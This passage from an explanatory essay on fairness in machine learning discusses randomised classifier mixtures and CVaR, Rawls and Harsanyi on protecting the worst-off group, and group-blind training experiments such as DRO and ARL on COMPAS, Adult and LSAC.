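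The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If all five failed the same tenth of the population, the mixture's CVaR would stay at 100%. The gain also depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the mixture and each single model have the same CVaR, 20%, and they are also equal at every larger $\alpha$.

### Training the models and choosing the mixture

To get models that make different mistakes, Zhai and colleagues use boosting, a family of methods that train models one after another, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Their main algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, works as follows:

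1. Train a model on the weighted examples, starting with equal weights.
2. Record which examples it gets wrong, and raise their weights.
3. Repeat until there are $T$ models.
4. Choose the probabilities $\lambda_s$ that give the lowest CVaR.

In the second step, the new weights are proportional to $\exp\big(c \sum_s \ell_i^s\big)$, where the sum counts how many models so far were wrong about example $i$, and $c$ is a step size. With $c = 1$, each further mistake on an example multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. This rule doesn't involve $\alpha$, so a developer can reuse the models for any $\alpha$ and redo only the last step.

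The last step is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. It uses the form of CVaR that has a threshold $\eta$ in place of the adversary:

$$\min_{\lambda,\, \eta} \; \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Big(0,\; \sum_s \lambda_s\, \ell_i^s - \eta\Big) \right\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_s \ge 0, \;\; \sum_s \lambda_s = 1.$$

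A related version, α-LPBoost, also uses a linear programme to choose the weights in each round. It finds the weights, each at most $1/(\alpha n)$, under which the best existing model does as badly as possible.

Theorem 5 gives a guarantee for α-AdaLPBoost. Suppose each model, on the weights it was trained with, has an error rate of at most $g$. With a suitable step size, an equal mixture of the $T$ models then has a CVaR of at most

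$$g + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{2T}}$$

on the training data. The second term shrinks as $T$ grows, but only if the step size shrinks too. In their experiments Zhai and colleagues set $c = 1$ throughout, and the same proof then leaves a gap of at least 12.5 percentage points above $g$, however many models they train. The linear programme may well do better than equal mixing, so this is a limit on the proof and not on the method's performance.

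### A majority vote of the same models

In the five-model example, at least four models are right about each person, so a majority vote is right about everyone. The vote is deterministic and has a CVaR of zero. The example therefore shows that drawing a model at random can beat using any single model, but not that randomness is necessary.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence for deterministic classifiers, which holds only within a given family. A vote of five models may lie outside the family the five came from. If the family is enlarged to include the vote, the vote has both the lowest average error and the lowest CVaR.

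In general, a vote that weights each model by its probability $\lambda_s$ can be wrong about a person only if $L_i$ is at least one half, so its loss is at most $2L_i$ for every person. Its CVaR is therefore at most twice that of the random mixture. It may be much lower, as in the example, but it can also reach that limit.

In the earlier example of 80 "pen" and 20 "pin" recordings that sound identical, a model that always answers "pen" and a model that always answers "pin" each have a CVaR of 100% at $\alpha = 0.2$. Choosing between them at random with equal probability lowers it to 50%. No deterministic classifier can match that in this example. A vote between the two models is a tie, and any fixed way of breaking the tie brings CVaR back to 100%.

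In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta took random mixtures trained to meet group-fairness goals and replaced each with a deterministic classifier. One of their replacements, thresholding, amounts to a weighted majority vote. They measured the difference between a protected group's true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds) and the overall rate. Voting left this difference almost unchanged on test data from COMPAS, but changed it by up to 11 percentage points on the law school data. A developer therefore has to check whether a vote preserves a mixture's fairness properties.

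### Before and after the draw

The 20% score in the five-model example is computed before a model is drawn. If the developer draws one model and uses it for everyone, 10% of people get a wrong answer whichever model is drawn, and the realised CVaR is 100%. If the developer instead draws separately for each of 1,000 people, about 100 still get wrong answers, and the realised CVaR falls only to about 96% on average.

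The difference comes from whether the averaging over models happens before or after taking the CVaR. Zhai and colleagues describe the CVaR of a randomised classifier as an expected CVaR, but their formula first averages each person's loss over the models and then takes the worst-off tenth, which gives 20%. Taking the CVaR of each model first and then averaging gives 100%. If a single model is drawn for everyone, a mixture's average realised CVaR can never be lower than the CVaR of its most accurate member, so the ranking is again determined by average error.

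A similar limit applies to dividing goods that arrive one at a time. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025) considers an opponent who adapts to the algorithm's choices, with fairness judged on the final allocation. It proves that if no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best achievable result, no randomised algorithm can either.

The score before the draw still limits the expected error rate of any group with a share of at least $\alpha$, provided that membership doesn't depend on the draw. In the five-model example, that limit is 20% for every group of at least a tenth of the population, compared with 100% for a single model. After the draw, someone can always define a group as the people who got wrong answers, which gives it a 100% error rate, but membership in that group depends partly on the draw. Randomising therefore gives a reason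 to disregard the unrestricted adversary's least plausible groups without requiring a list of the others.

This protection is much stronger if the developer randomly draws a model separately for each person. In a hidden group of 1,000 people who each face a 20% chance of error, separate draws will usually give an error rate within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%. If the developer draws a single model for everyone, a group made up of people whom one particular model misclassifies has a 20% chance of a 100% error rate.

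Other fairness measures likewise still hold after the random draw. Agarwal and Deshpande, in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), study demographic parity, which requires the classifier to accept the same proportion of each group. In one of their examples, the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy it accept everyone or reject everyone, and each has an error rate of 1/2. A randomised classifier satisfies it with an error rate of 3/8. Demographic parity compares averages over fixed groups, so the realised acceptance rates will also be nearly equal in a large population with a separate draw for each person.

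### The experiments

Zhai and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS (the reoffending dataset), CelebA (celebrity photographs), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 categories). They used a three-layer network for COMPAS and larger image-recognition networks for the others. For each dataset, they compared their method's CVaR of the 0-1 loss with that of a single ERM model, the deterministic baseline, at a range of values of $\alpha$.

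The random mixture had the lower CVaR when $\alpha$ was small. A larger $\alpha$ leaves less to gain, because CVaR approaches the average error, which ERM already targets, and equals it at $\alpha = 1$.

This standard is easy to meet at small $\alpha$. A deterministic classifier that misclassifies a third of people has a CVaR of 100% at any $\alpha$ up to a third. On a task with two possible answers, a coin toss that ignores the input has an expected loss of one half for everyone, so its CVaR is 50% at every $\alpha$. So the coin toss has a lower CVaR than the classifier at any $\alpha$ below two thirds, though it makes many more mistakes. To show that boosting is useful, an experiment should compare it with simple ways of adding randomness, and report average error alongside CVaR.

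A majority vote of the boosted models would have been another informative baseline, since it would separate the benefit of combining models from the benefit of randomness, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes one. The paper also reports no error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

The choice of measure matters more for a case based on fairness. The experiments measure CVaR, not the error rate of the worst-off group, and Zhai and colleagues caution that their method doesn't guarantee an improvement for that group. CVaR is an upper bound on the group's expected error rate, so it can fall without the group's error rate falling. In the five-model example, suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population and a developer would otherwise have used a model that makes no errors on it. If one of the other models misclassifies every member of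 the minority, mixing all five raises the minority's error rate from 0% to 20%, even as CVaR falls from 100% to 20%.

Zhai and colleagues also warn that improving performance on the worst-off examples may worsen it on the majority. In the "pen" and "pin" example, the equal mixture cuts expected minority errors from 20 to 10 but raises expected majority errors from 0 to 40.

### Whether a chance of a correct answer is enough

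Randomising a classifier spreads the risk of errors beforehand, but this is not obviously fairer if somebody bears those errors whatever the outcome of the draw. Economists and philosophers have argued about a simpler version of this question since 1967, when the economist Peter Diamond raised it as an objection to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism.

Suppose two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, such as a kidney, and it would be equally good for either to get it. Under a standard principle of rational choice, two options are equally good if they lead to equally good results however chance turns out. Tossing a coin would then be no better than giving the kidney to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

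CVaR computed before the draw is consistent with Diamond's position. The five models have the same realised CVaR, so by the standard principle a random choice among them should be no better than any one of them, but the mixture's CVaR before the draw is 20% instead of 100%. Realised CVaR follows the standard principle and does not rate the mixture as better than a single model.

A common reply to Diamond is that having had a fair chance is part of the outcome. Losing a coin toss is then better than never having been considered, and the standard principle no longer conflicts with a preference for tossing the coin. This makes the preference consistent, but it doesn't establish how much the chance is worth to someone who ends up with nothing. Using CVaR means assuming a value for it, because CVaR treats a 20% risk of a wrong answer as equivalent to a sure loss one fifth as large.

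The philosopher John Broome gives a reason to value the chance. He argues that people have claims to a good when fairness requires that they be given it, and that an unmet claim doesn't disappear because someone else's was stronger. A lottery gives each claimant a chance at the good, which serves as a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Broome therefore recommends lotteries even when claims are unequal, weighted so that people with stronger claims have better chances.

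Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to jobs, medical treatment and welfare benefits. They take seriously an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker, which they adapt to two patients who need the same kidney. One has a 99% chance of surviving with it and the other has a 1% chance. It would be very unfair to the first patient if the second won the kidney in a weighted lottery. They therefore suggest giving some of the resources outright to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery only among people near the cut-off.

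They also argue that a developer who picks the top candidates treats the model's predictions as more certain than they are. One of their methods resembles a random mixture of models. They trained 11 models on different samples of Swiss unemployment records to select the quarter of people most at risk of long-term unemployment. Everyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place, and a lottery allocated the remaining places, with each person's chance proportional to the number of models that selected them. With random forests, a common type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places. Overall, 64.1% of places went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year, compared with 64.3% without a lottery. Choosing at random among people on whom the models disagree may therefore make the selection only slightly less accurate.

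Research funders use lotteries for similar reasons. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) names uncertainty about the relative quality of proposals as a key motivation for randomising grant decisions, though it calls the current procedures ad hoc.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are more sceptical of weighted lotteries. They point out that Broome gives no argument for them beyond finding the alternative implausible, and suggest that when claims are unequal, fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right about the ideal, adding randomness doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to it. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

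The two papers also disagree about exclusion, partly because they model different situations. In simulations by Jain and colleagues, several decision-makers choose from the same pool of people, and more than one can choose the same person. Lotteries spread the selections across more people, so fewer are rejected by all of them. In Hedden and Raghavan's main example, each firm hires one person from those who remain. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people are left without a job whatever algorithms the firms use.

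A further difficulty in applying this to classification is that correct answers are often not scarce. A kidney can go to only one patient, but in the five-model example a majority vote gives everyone a correct answer, so there is no reason to distribute the errors by lottery. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that, in hiring, combining many algorithms into one can work at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt that this is always practical.

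The "pen" and "pin" case does involve scarcity, since any answer fails someone. But Diamond's coin toss leaves the total benefit unchanged, while the equal mixture of the two answers raises the expected number of errors from 20 to 50. A person could therefore accept Diamond's argument about the kidney and still reject the equal mixture.

Random answers are also hard to explain to the people affected. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, summarises an objection from a growing literature that outcomes are hard to justify on substantive grounds when they depend on which of several equally defensible models was chosen. Using a single model doesn't remove the problem, since the developer may have chosen it just as arbitrarily, and it means the same people bear the consequences every time.

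Zhai and colleagues include repeated use among their caveats, and it can help or harm. If the recogniser draws a model at random for every voice command, a person with a 20% chance of error will be misheard about one time in five, whereas a single model might mishear that person every time. Over many commands, the person's share of correct answers approaches 80%, so the worry that only outcomes matter becomes much weaker. But Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that catches 99% of messages at random, which a spammer can get past by sending hundreds of copies. For a loan or a medical diagnosis, two attempts with the same information might give different answers.

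Developers can prevent this by computing the "random" number from the person's data, a technique called hashing, so that the same data always get the same answer. However, nearly identical people may then get different answers. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that in the worst case such pairs get different answers almost half the time, about as often as if the answers came from coin tosses. Using one random cut-off for everybody treats similar people alike, but an unfavourable cut-off can then affect a whole group at once. With either method, an applicant who gets a wrong answer will get it again on every later attempt if their data don't change.

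Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their defence of randomness, because defendants aren't competing for a scarce good and a court should assess each of them separately. On that view, using a random mixture to predict reoffending, the task in the COMPAS dataset, would be unfair to real defendants even if it lowered CVaR.

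## Moral arguments for protecting the worst-off group

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, classifier A makes 100 errors and classifier B makes 120, but A misclassifies 64 of the 100 minority members and B only 12. If the population won't change, a developer who chooses B needs a moral reason for accepting 20 extra errors. Hashimoto and colleagues take their reason from Rawls. They don't address whether Rawls was right, and they leave the search for a suitable philosophical framework to future work.

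### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls's difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged members of society. It ranks below two other requirements, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls argues for all three through a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents or values, so they can't favour themselves. Since anyone might turn out to be among the worst-off, Rawls thinks they would use the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome.

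He did not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational under three conditions:

- The choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The option that maximin selects guarantees them something acceptable, and they care relatively little about gaining more.
- The other options could leave them with something they could not accept.

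The choice is also final, because nobody can renegotiate the principles after learning their place in society. Even someone who enjoys gambling would have reason not to risk losing the freedom to practise their religion.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, accepts the thought experiment, which he had used before Rawls, but rejects the decision rule. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, and the second requires a flight. Maximin tells them to stay, however unlikely a crash is, because the worst outcome of flying is death. Harsanyi's choosers instead assume an equal chance of ending up as each of the $n$ members of society. If $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$, the expected utility of a society is

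$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, u_i,$$

so they choose the society with the highest average utility.

Rawls objects that the choosers have no evidence for these probabilities. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid probabilities altogether. If someone chooses a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins over one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, they show that they think a win is at least as likely as a loss. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that belief.

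He also mentions that the $1/n$ can be read as a moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight, rather than as a guess about anything. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the whole disagreement is moral. Rawls excludes probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality.

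### The dispute as a choice of weights

Suppose someone behind the veil has to choose between classifiers A and B, and will belong to the minority with probability $q$. Their chance of an error is

$$0.64\,q + 0.04\,(1-q) = 0.04 + 0.6\,q$$

under A and 0.12 under B. B is therefore better if $q$ is above 13.3%. Harsanyi's chooser is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people, so $q$ is 10% and A wins. Maximin considers each classifier from the position of whichever group it serves worse, and B wins by 12% to 64%.

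Distributionally robust optimisation over the two groups allows a range of values for $q$ and scores each classifier at the worst value in the range. A range that contains only 10% gives the average loss, and a range from 0 to 100% gives the worst-group loss. Even a narrow range can change the choice of classifier. For example, if $q$ may lie anywhere between 5% and 15%, A scores 13% and B scores 12%.

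Such a range is hard to defend as uncertainty about who one will be. If the minority makes up exactly 10% of the population and one is equally likely to be anybody, the probability of belonging to it is 10%. The range could describe a forecast that the minority may grow. Otherwise it has to be a moral weight. Setting $q$ to 15% means counting each minority member 1.5 times and each majority member 0.94 times. A developer who sets the radius on grounds of justice therefore has to explain why an error affecting a minority member should count that much more.

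The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an intermediate position, in which people behind the veil give the worse-off extra weight, but not all the weight, based on their rank in the distribution. CVaR also weights people by rank, but it gives zero weight to everybody above the worst-off fraction $\alpha$.

Hashimoto and colleagues cite *The utilitarian contract* (Mueller, Tollison and Willett, 1974) for the objection that Rawls's theory is extremely risk-averse. Mueller and colleagues propose a more general contract theory, which they see as a bridge between utilitarianism and Rawls. Rawls's answer to the charge was that his choosers are cautious because their liberties and life prospects are at stake, not because they have a special taste for caution, much as a person with no fear of risk may still insure their house. That answer depends on high stakes, and the stakes are much lower for most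 classifiers.

### What is at stake in one model

The first of Rawls's conditions fails when a developer knows how large the groups are. This may not matter much, because he later said that his argument relies mainly on the other two conditions. Whether those hold depends on what the model is for. The argument has some force when a recogniser is the only way to reach a benefits office. A 64% error rate could then shut people out altogether, while at 12% callers can repeat themselves, and a further reduction to 4% matters less. If the recogniser only turns the lights on and off, a 64% error rate is a nuisance that people can live with.

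Rawls's maximin argument may not support minimising worst-group loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls came to think maximin alone could not justify the difference principle. A society might protect basic liberties and opportunities, guarantee a decent minimum income, and then maximise average utility. Nobody in it would face an intolerable outcome, so it would not meet Rawls's third condition for using maximin, which is that the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes.

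The same alternative exists for classifiers. Suppose a third classifier, C, has an error rate of 18% on the minority and 10% on the majority. It makes 108 errors in total, compared with B's 120. If an error rate of up to 20% is tolerable for any group, a developer can minimise average error subject to that limit and choose C. Minimising worst-group loss would still mean choosing B.

Rawls's main argument for going beyond a guaranteed minimum is reciprocity: the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off. Moving from B to C spares 18 majority members an error but adds 6 errors in the minority, so reciprocity counts against it. Rawls also argues that people who lose out in this way will come to resent the arrangement and lose self-respect. Both arguments concern citizens who cooperate over a lifetime under institutions they can't easily leave, so they apply less well to customers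 who can switch to another app.

Hashimoto and colleagues also borrow Rawls's claim that the difference principle is stable because minorities consent to the arrangement and try to maintain it. Rawls wanted citizens to support their institutions out of a sense of justice. Stability in the paper's mathematical model is different, because users stay when their losses are low, whatever they think of the system's fairness. In practice, they might also stay because there is no competitor.

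### From social positions to errors

Rawls's principles apply primarily to the "basic structure" of society, which includes the constitution and the main economic institutions but not obviously a speech recogniser. He used this limit to answer one of Harsanyi's counterexamples, in which a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. The difference principle appears to require giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's treatment of patients.

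Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept", because a national health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients. Either view is a problem for using Rawls in machine learning. If Rawls is right, the difference principle doesn't apply to one company's classifier. If Harsanyi is right, it does, but so do the counterexamples. For example, a classifier that lowers A's minority error rate from 64% to 63% but raises the majority's from 4% to 60% has the lower worst-group loss, even though it would spare one person an error and cause 504 new ones.

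Some systems may belong to the basic structure after all. If nearly every lender used the same credit score, it could shape people's prospects as much as many laws do. But justice would then depend on how all such institutions work together, and a rule that protects the worst-off in each decision might not protect them overall. *Objections to John Rawls's difference principle* (Edward, 2026) summarises a similar argument by the philosopher D. W. Haslett. A society that applies the difference principle separately to each of a series of economic choices can leave its worst-off group with less than if it had maximised the total gain each time.

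An example with three services and three equally large groups shows how this can happen with classifiers. For each service, the developer can choose between two models:

- The even model has an error rate of 10% for every group.
- The uneven model has a rate of 2% for two of the groups and 12% for the remaining one.

Minimising worst-group loss selects the even model for all three services, which gives every group an average error rate of 10%. If each uneven model does badly on a different group, choosing the uneven models would lower every group's average to 5.3%. If the same group did worst each time, its average would be 12%, and there would be a reason to protect it. A developer cannot tell which situation applies from the errors of a single model.

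Rawls identifies the worst-off by income and wealth rather than by error rate. He suggests, for example, counting people with less than half the median income, or people with no more income and wealth than an unskilled worker. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 30% for well-paid foreign executives and 15% for low-paid local workers. Minimising worst-group loss helps the executives, whereas Rawls would give priority to the workers. To follow him, a developer would need to know people's incomes as well as their error rates.

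Rawls's difference principle does not cover some of the clearest cases of bad service. He restricts the least advantaged to people whose physical needs and psychological capacities are within the normal range, and leaves serious disability to other principles. A person whose speech a recogniser cannot transcribe because of an impairment may therefore have a strong claim, but not under the difference principle. For hiring systems, fair equality of opportunity would take priority over the difference principle.

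The argument also assumes that prediction errors reduce people's welfare. Lahoti and colleagues treat a correct prediction as raising a person's utility. This is plausible for speech recognition, but a borrower may be better off if a lender wrongly approves a loan than if it correctly refuses one.

### What makes a set of people a group

The difference principle can give opposite answers depending on how one divides the population. J. E. J. Altham made this objection in 1973, in an argument that Edward also summarises. One division of society into three groups favours one economy, and merging two of the groups favours the other. The same can happen with classifiers. Suppose three groups of speakers are equally large, and that speakers X and Y use two dialects of one language:

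| | Speakers X | Speakers Y | Speakers Z | X and Y merged | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 30% | 2% | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Second classifier | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With three groups, the second classifier has the lower worst-group loss, 20% compared with 30%. If the developer merges the two dialects into one group, the first classifier has the lower worst-group loss, 16% compared with 20%, even though neither classifier has changed and everyone is treated as before.

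If every person is a separate group and receives one answer, the two classifiers are tied, each with a worst-group loss of 100%. Leximin, a common version of the difference principle, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. It therefore selects the classifier with fewer errors. Treating the whole population as one group also favors that classifier, so the second classifier can be preferred only with groupings that are neither too coarse nor too fine.

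Rawls wanted to add up or average benefits within a least advantaged group rather than apply leximin, as Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged*. He admitted to a "serious difficulty" in defining this group and thought any precise definition would be partly arbitrary. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that the difficulty is theoretical as well as practical. Suppose the group consists of everyone with less than the average benefit, and that judgements about which society is more just never form a cycle. Then one society can't be more just than another if its worst-off person has less, however much the others in the group gain, which leaves almost no room for the averaging Rawls wanted.

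CVaR still averages benefits, but only over a fixed share of the population, the worst-off. If three people have benefits of 1, 10 and 10, the worst-off two thirds have an average of 5.5. With benefits of 2, 8 and 10, that average is 5, so CVaR ranks the first distribution higher even though its worst-off person has less. This example depends on benefits taking many values. Under the 0-1 loss, the worst-off fraction is the set of misclassified people, plus others if there are too few errors to fill it.

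That set is a poor candidate for a group with a claim of justice, because its membership depends on the classifier. The people in it under A are largely different from those in it under B, so B does not improve "their" position. A group defined by accent has the same members whichever classifier the developer chooses. Accent also affects how well other systems serve the same people and may accompany other disadvantages, so the group's members share a complaint that ten randomly misheard speakers don't have.

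By this standard, being computationally identifiable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to have a strong claim to protection. A simple function could pick out left-handed people born in March, but a high error rate among them would normally be bad luck rather than a pattern of disadvantage. A minority may have a strong claim even if no function of the recorded data can identify its members. Hashimoto and colleagues cite Altham's related criticism that Rawls attends to an abstract worst-off group rather than to demographic groups or individuals.

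A misclassified person outside the worst-off group can still complain. But if the harm is the same for everyone, each person's complaint is equally strong, and minimising average error keeps the number of complaints as low as possible.

### Priority, sufficiency and equality

Several other moral views can favour B without requiring maximin. According to the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but large enough benefits to better-off people can still outweigh it. Moving from A to B prevents 52 errors in the minority and causes 72 in the majority, so B is better if an error in the minority counts for more than about 1.4 errors in the majority. For the classifier that spared one minority member an error but caused errors for 504 other people, the ratio would have to exceed 504 to justify the exchange, whereas under maximin the exchange is justified at any ratio.

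A utilitarian can reach the same conclusion about B if errors actually do more harm to minority members, for example because they have no other way to use the service. Diminishing returns, which Hashimoto and colleagues associate with Harsanyi's alternative to Rawls, can have a similar effect. Suppose people use the recogniser many times, and the harm to each person is the square of their error rate. Total harm is then

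$$100 \times 0.64^2 + 900 \times 0.04^2 = 42.4$$

for A and $1000 \times 0.12^2 = 14.4$ for B. Much of B's appeal may come from such facts about harm, without any special principle for the worst-off group. Harsanyi himself allowed maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation, partly because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people's utilities. A utilitarian developer who doesn't know how much an error costs each group could use worst-group loss for the same reason.

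The sufficiency view holds that what matters is whether people have enough. The 20% limit that led to classifier C is an example. If the limit is achievable, this approach avoids extreme sacrifices for tiny gains, but somebody has to choose the limit. Rawls made a similar complaint about a guaranteed minimum income, that people would never stop arguing about its size. The sufficiency view also gives no reason to help a group whose error rate is 19%, even if helping would require almost no sacrifice from others.

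If equality matters in itself, the developer should reduce the gap between groups, which is 60 percentage points for A and zero for B. The levelling-down objection is that the developer could also close A's gap by deliberately raising the majority's error rate to 64% too, which would cause 540 more errors and help nobody. Most egalitarians would reply that equality is only one value among several, so the levelled-down classifier can be better in one respect but much worse overall.

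Lahoti and colleagues prefer worst-group performance because it permits inequalities, whereas a rule that only compares groups is satisfied just as well by lowering the better-served group's accuracy as by raising the other's. Worst-group loss never favours levelling down, but it doesn't rule it out. If the worst-off group has 64% accuracy, lowering the better-served group's accuracy to 64% leaves the worst-group score unchanged. The developer therefore needs a second rule, such as choosing the model with the lower average error in a tie.

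All of these views depend on whether the unit of concern is a person or a group. The table below shows their verdicts on A and B when each person receives one answer and every error does the same harm. The priority row again measures harm as the square of the error rate, and the sufficiency row requires a correct answer if the unit is a person, or an error rate of at most 20% if it is a group.

| View | Comparing individuals | Comparing the two groups |
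|---|---|---|
| Average utility | A: 100 errors against 120 | A: 10% against 12% |
| Maximin, with leximin for ties | A: 100 errors against 120 | B: 12% against 64% |
| Priority | A: total harm of 100 against 120 | B: total harm of 14.4 against 42.4 |
| Sufficiency | A: 100 people without enough against 120 | B: no group over the limit, against one |
| Equality | A: variance of 0.090 against 0.106 | B: gap of 0 points against 60 |

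Every view favours A when it is applied to individuals, because each person's loss is 0 or 1 and none of the views depends on who the person is. Concern for the worse-off is therefore not enough by itself to avoid the proofs about average error. The developer also needs information that a single answer doesn't contain.

Group labels are one source of such information, and they are needed to calculate worst-group loss, limit group error rates or measure the gap between groups. Repeated use can also provide it. Suppose a recogniser records how often each user has to correct it, and every member of a group is misheard at that group's rate. The worst-served tenth of users then have an error rate of 64% under A and 12% under B, so priority, sufficiency and CVaR can all favour B without anyone knowing which users belong to the minority. Data on people's other disadvantages, such as low income,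 could also support giving those people priority.

None of these views depends on predicting a change in the population, but they require the error rates in the developer's data to match those that real users experience. Average utility also requires the group proportions to match. If the minority makes up 15% of users rather than the 10% in the data, A's average error rate is 13% and B's is still 12%, so a utilitarian who relied on the data would wrongly choose A. This mismatch would not affect worst-group loss, which depends only on how well the data represent the people within each group.

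## Experiments in which the learning algorithm never sees the groups

Researchers test a group-blind method by hiding the group labels during training and then using them to break down the test results by group. The experiments here date from 2018 to 2024. Some hide the labels until the test, while others use them earlier to choose settings or to decide which trained model to keep, which makes a method look better than it would for a developer without labels.

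### Simulated users and borrowed tweets

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested DRO in a simulation in which users leave. The two groups are clusters of points, each with its own linear rule for the correct label. One boundary works well for both clusters, but the best boundary for either cluster gets only half of the other's points right. In each round, 1,000 new users join each group, each group loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate, and the researchers refit a linear classifier.

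One group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs with ERM, but stayed at about 80% with chi-squared DRO. DRO also got 75% accuracy on a group that made up only 1% of the data, although its settings corresponded to a minimum group size of 20%.

DRO could do this because the surrogate loss, unlike the 0-1 loss, measures how wrong an answer is. The researchers trained on the logistic loss, ignored all losses below 0.95, and fixed the length of the classifier's weight vector at 1, so a point counts only if it lies more than 0.46 units on the wrong side of the boundary. A boundary that suits one cluster leaves many of the other's points far on the wrong side, so DRO avoids it. The simulation also has a good compromise that a linear classifier can reach, which real data may not have.

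The autocomplete study used 366,361 tweets in African-American English (AAE) and Standard-American English (SAE), classified by estimates of the writers' demographics. The researchers trained ten models to suggest the next word from the previous one, five with ERM and five with DRO, and varied the share of AAE tweets from 10% to 90%. Each worker, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then copied ten tweets in one of the dialects using one model's suggestions. Fifty workers tested each combination of model and dialect, 1,000 in total.

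For AAE, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 with ERM to 4.0 with DRO on a five-point scale, and retention rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for SAE. Because a fully online experiment would have cost too much, the researchers simulated rather than observed whether users stayed or left over several rounds, by interpolating between the survey results and applying the retention model.

The survey is also an indirect measure of how well the system serves AAE speakers. Workers copied the tweets they were given, whatever dialect they used. For the retention question, they said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing, which might be very different from those tweets. For the satisfaction question, they said how happy they were with the task as a whole. With 50 answers, a retention rate of 0.70 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

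Under DRO, the workers who copied AAE tweets ended up more satisfied than those who copied SAE tweets. Their comments suggested they valued completions of slang more than those of common words. Hashimoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the training loss and human satisfaction don't quite match. The study is therefore evidence that DRO can change a system in ways people like, but weaker evidence about whether AAE speakers would keep using it.

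### Records about people

In 2020 Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL, whose adversary sees features and labels, on the income dataset Adult (40,701 people), the law school dataset LSAC (27,479) and the reoffending dataset COMPAS (7,215). On LSAC the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. The researchers chose all of ARL's settings by overall AUC, so they did not use group labels until the test. They then calculated AUC for Black people, white people, men, women and the four combinations of race and sex.

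These are the lowest group AUCs, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | ERM | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat DRO on all three datasets, but it beat ERM only slightly on Adult and LSAC and did worse than ERM on COMPAS. DRO did much worse than ERM on LSAC and COMPAS. ARL's overall AUC was also about 0.01 higher than ERM's on Adult and LSAC, so its gains there didn't come with lower average performance.

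The lowest group AUC is a poor guide to which groups gained. On Adult, white men had the lowest AUC under ARL, and it had barely changed, from 0.879 to 0.881. The AUC for Black women rose from 0.875 to 0.942. DRO tuned for overall AUC did nearly as well for Black women, at 0.933, but the lowest AUC in the table doesn't reflect this because white men did worse under DRO. On LSAC, white women had the lowest AUC under ERM, at 0.790, compared with 0.828 for Black students, so a method that raises the lowest AUC on that dataset helps white women.

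A linear model was used to predict race and sex, to test whether ARL's adversary could find the groups. Its results seem less impressive given the sizes of those groups. In the versions of the datasets that Li and colleagues use, the smallest of the four race-by-sex groups makes up 4.8% of Adult, 2.7% of the law school data and 9.5% of COMPAS. Each race and each sex contains two of these groups, so the larger race or sex can make up at most 90%, 95% and 81% of the data, respectively.

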